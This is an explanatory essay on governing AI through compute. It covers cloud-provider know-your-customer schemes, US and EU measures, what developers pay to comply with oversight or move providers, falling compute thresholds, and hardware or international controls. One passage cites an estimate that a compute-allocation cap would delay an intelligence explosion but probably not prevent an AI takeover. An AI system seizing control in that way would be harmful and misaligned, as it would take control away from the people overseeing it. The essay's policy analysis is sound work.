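Data, algorithms and trained models are hard for a government to control because developers can copy them easily. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to control. Large AI projects need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Chip owners can deny others access, and the amount of compute a chip supplies is measurable. A few companies dominate key steps in making advanced chips, which gives governments a small number of places to intervene.

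In the best-known plan for using these properties, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that US providers check their largest customers as banks check theirs. A customer that wanted more than a set amount of compute would supply proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and real owners. The provider would compare these with government registers, keep records and report customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as a company with unclear funding. It would also refuse or suspend service where the government required it. Egan and Heim advised against a complete ban on Chinese customers, partly because providers could restrict access later if risks emerged.

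Providers already have much of the information they need, because they bill by the chip-hour. They can estimate a customer's total from

operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. Using the earlier assumptions of 40% of peak speed and the published H100 speed, about 32,000 chips would be enough. A provider that monitored only the number of chips could therefore set its alert threshold at half or twice the right level. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the speed of a customer's cluster as well as its total operations, since a developer could train part of a model with one provider and finish it with another.

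Providers could also check what customers tell them. Training and serving a model leave different patterns in network traffic, chip activity and power use, which a provider can see without reading the customer's code. A customer could disguise a training run, but usually only by making it less efficient. Without access to a customer's files, providers can't yet check details such as which data it used or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues suggest that "confidential computing", hardware that lets a customer prove one fact about a job while keeping the rest secret, could eventually let providers check these details without seeing the files.

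Enforcement through cloud providers is weakest when the developer and the provider are the same company or close partners. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic while renting it chips. Both partners benefit from fast progress, so Heim and colleagues propose outside inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

### What has become law

Most proposals to regulate cloud providers have not become law. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require US providers to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations. The rule Commerce proposed in January 2024 would also have made providers identify all their foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had completed the rule.

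| Measure | What it asks of cloud providers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and Commerce's proposed rule | Identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs | Order revoked in January 2025, rule incomplete at that point |
| California's SB 1047 | Identify customers able to train the largest models, and be able to shut their work down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing, as its duties fall on AI developers | Became law in September 2025 |
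| EU AI Act | Nothing comparable, as developers notify the Commission of models above 10^25 operations | Law |
| Cloud Security Act | Allows voluntary reports of suspected misuse | Introduced in June 2026 |
| US remote-access rule | Investigate customers' ownership and obtain licences to serve some of them | In force since November 2026 |

California and the EU regulate developers directly and rely largely on developers' own reports. The remote-access rule requires data centres to check their customers' nationality, but not their safety practices. None of the US measures in the table now requires a provider to report a large training run by, for example, an Indian or American company.

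A provider that reported suspected misuse might break the law. According to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), existing law stops companies from disclosing customer content or records to the government. The proposed Cloud Security Act would let them tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. One of its sponsors, John Moolenaar, said it would require providers to verify who their users are, but the article describes only voluntary reporting.

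The experience of US banks is a reason to doubt that voluntary reporting would achieve much. Egan and Heim recount that from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce the legal duty to report large transactions, banks mostly ignored it. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

### Complying or moving

A developer that dislikes oversight is in a much easier position than one that has lost its chips. It can keep working with its old provider while it prepares to move, so the recovery time that made up half of the Malaysian developer's loss costs it almost nothing. It would leave if

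compliance cost + value of avoiding oversight > cost of the move + lasting gap × monthly value of the work × months

The developer with 5,000 H100s from the earlier estimates pays about $10 million a month in rent. Suppose that complying takes two members of staff, at the same $15,000 a month each. Moving to another provider with Nvidia chips takes ten engineers two months, a week of full-scale testing on both sets of chips and $500,000 in egress fees. The table compares its options over 24 months:

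| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Comply with oversight | $0.7 million |
| Comply, but wait a month for approval with the chips idle | $10.7 million |
| Move to an Nvidia provider with no oversight duties | $3.1 million |
| Move to Chinese chips, with a lasting gap of 0.4 | $100 million |

The developer saves $2.4 million by staying and complying, so it stays if it has no reason to avoid oversight. But that saving is only 1% of its rent, too little to influence a developer with a strong reason to avoid oversight. A developer that expected a regulator to stop a three-month training run would risk losing $30 million of rent by staying. Delay could also drive away developers that are willing to comply, because an approval process that left the chips idle for more than about a week would cost them more than moving.

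Switching costs are therefore highest for customers that matter little for AI oversight. The bank in the earlier estimates would need $72 million and two years to rebuild its systems elsewhere, but it does not train powerful models. Developers that rent bare chips are the main target of oversight, and they can move to a similar provider in weeks.

Egan and Heim expected the burden of their scheme to be low because only a few customers would be above the threshold, but there is a risk that the burden will grow. They cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022.

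### When models need less compute

A developer can also fall outside oversight without changing provider. If it learns to train an equally capable model with less compute, its usage may fall below the threshold at which the provider has to check, and switching costs do not prevent this.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released this year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. A regulator that relied on outside estimates would therefore have been wrong about which models a 10^26 threshold covered, which is a good argument for using providers' billing records.

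Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models if used on its own, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. It expects the change to affect its own models more than most other developers' models because it believes it trains more efficiently.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly compute needs fall. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, then assumed that

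capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with 1/e^(Δb/k) as much compute. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, since the models in each family share one training method. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, each year.

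The estimate is very uncertain because k differed between families:

| Basis for the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a 10^26 model needs only 10^25 | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4 times | 20 months | 6 × 10^24 |
| Average of the three families | 6 times | 15 months | 3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 20 times | 9 months | 3 × 10^23 |
| Top of the range | 50 times | 7 months | 4 × 10^22 |

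The low end of the range is no fall at all, which Kaplan's figures make hard to believe. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result, which is far above earlier estimates.

At the central rate, training a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 by early 2028. A data centre just below the remote-access rule's threshold could do that in about 13 months. A Chinese developer that never recovered its lost chips could then train a model as capable as one that now needs 32,000 H100s for three months. But it would need to know the improved methods, and leading companies keep many of theirs secret.

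This also changes what the lasting gap means. The developer that keeps 60% of its computing power after moving to Chinese chips could match its old results after three and a half months of progress in methods at the central rate. It would still be behind competitors with Nvidia chips, because they would be using the better methods too.

The same problem affects plans for international agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for proposals that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models and that the strongest probably used more. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that an equivalent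 model trained with newer methods would take about 10^26. If that is right, a 10^26 threshold would barely cover a new model as strong as Fable 5.0, and would soon stop covering such models.

Total compute is still growing quickly. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At October's rental price, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $190 million, or 2% of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for serving customers, experiments and other research, none of which counts toward a threshold for single training runs.

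Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide all their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research on making models more capable and 19% for serving customers. A regulator could then cap the research share. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year, though they think that would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover. Auditors could compare a company's disclosures with its providers' bills, and the company could not escape the cap by training a single model more efficiently.

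How fast a threshold becomes obsolete also depends on its purpose. A government that wants to watch whichever developers are most advanced can look for the largest compute budgets, since leading companies tend to spend their savings on more research. A government that wants to watch for a fixed danger, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons, has to lower the threshold every year. After two years at the central rate, 760 H100s could reach the new threshold in under four months, and the scheme would cover far more customers.

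### Attaching duties to chips

In the example, a move to Chinese chips costs about 30 times as much as a move to another Nvidia provider. A government can therefore make evasion much more expensive by attaching oversight duties to US-designed chips. As a condition of buying them, a data centre in any country would have to identify its large customers and report their training runs. These duties would also apply to a developer that bought its own Nvidia chips, which a rule for cloud services might not cover.

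Like a sales ban, such conditions would miss chips already delivered. Duties on providers can take effect sooner because, as Richardson and colleagues point out, they also cover compute that is already running.

Sastry and colleagues discuss building the control into the hardware. A chip could limit how many others it connects to, so that nobody could build a large training cluster from such chips. A regulator could disable chips remotely, or require several parties to approve a risky training run before the chips would start it. Some of these ideas still needed basic research when they wrote. Foreign buyers would also have to trust Washington to use a remote switch only for safety, and many would not. More intrusive controls give buyers more reason to buy chips elsewhere, a risk Sastry and colleagues call "decoupling".

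### Common rules across countries

A developer can make the $3.1 million move only if some provider with Nvidia chips has no oversight duties. The United States could remove much of that choice on its own. It hosts 54% of the world's compute capacity, according to a Synergy Research Group estimate cited by Richardson and colleagues. If US companies also operate 48% of the capacity abroad, the US government has legal authority over roughly three quarters of the total, because of either its location or the provider's nationality. This figure is approximate because it combines computing capacity with investment value. The remaining quarter is still more than enough for a determined developer.

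Heim and colleagues therefore want countries to adopt similar duties. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that don't meet them. They also discuss a "club approach", in which only countries that adopt the oversight rules could buy advanced chips.

Governments have reasons to refuse. Lax rules could attract data centres to a country, as low taxes attracted multinational companies to Ireland. Other governments would object to a US agency collecting reports on their companies, and the EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the customer's own government, which would share some information with the US government. That would make agreement easier, but each government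 would decide how strictly to oversee its national champions.

The club could also reduce sales of American chips. It works only while the United States and its allies make the best ones. According to CSET, allies would first need to change their own export laws because no other country has a power equivalent to the US power to restrict what its citizens and companies do abroad.

### Narrow targets

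A rule that affects few customers gives few customers a reason to switch providers. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made US providers identify every foreign customer, including those renting an ordinary web server. An official advisory committee had warned that this broad approach would harm privacy, make US providers less competitive and do little against cyberattacks. A scheme limited to very large AI customers avoids most of these problems.

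A narrow scheme is easier to evade. After US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller deposits, a practice known as structuring. A developer could likewise divide a training run among several providers. Heim and colleagues thought this would be difficult because a meaningfully better model usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last one. With a threshold just above current models, a developer would have to divide the work among more than ten providers, and few companies can supply clusters of that size.

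That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. If a developer can advance the frontier below 10^26 operations, it doesn't need to divide the work. A lower threshold would restore some of the protection, but it would cover more customers and raise the total cost of compliance. Providers could also share information to detect structuring, though Egan and Heim note that US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other.

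A compute threshold low enough to catch every dangerous model would also cover ordinary businesses. Egan and Heim mention specialised models that need little compute but could help design chemical or biological weapons. They leave those models to other safeguards and accept that their scheme would cover only the most powerful general models.

### Conditions on continued access

A government can gain more by threatening to suspend access than by suspending it. In the central estimate, losing access would cost the developer in Malaysia $142 million over two years, while complying with oversight would cost it less than $1 million. As long as it had no other source of Nvidia chips, it would almost certainly comply. The government would learn about its training runs, and the developer would keep buying from suppliers that Washington can regulate.

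The threat of a cut-off is weaker if customers who follow the rules also fear one. In the earlier example, a second supplier was worth its cost only when the yearly chance of a cut-off was above about 9%. A compliant customer that puts its chance at 1% has little reason to add one. Using safety conditions to win trade concessions would raise that chance for all customers, including those that follow the rules.

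Clear limits help keep the fear low. Heim and colleagues call for formal rules on when developers can use large amounts of compute, direct contact between providers and regulators, and a process for appeals and corrections. The drawback is a slower response when a model really is dangerous. A developer that receives a warning can copy a terabyte of model weights over a 10-gigabit line in 13 minutes and continue elsewhere. A provider could immediately pause the training run and block copying of the weights, while leaving the customer's other services running during an appeal. If the regulator was wrong, the pause would have cost the developer in the example about $330,000 a day in rent for idle chips.
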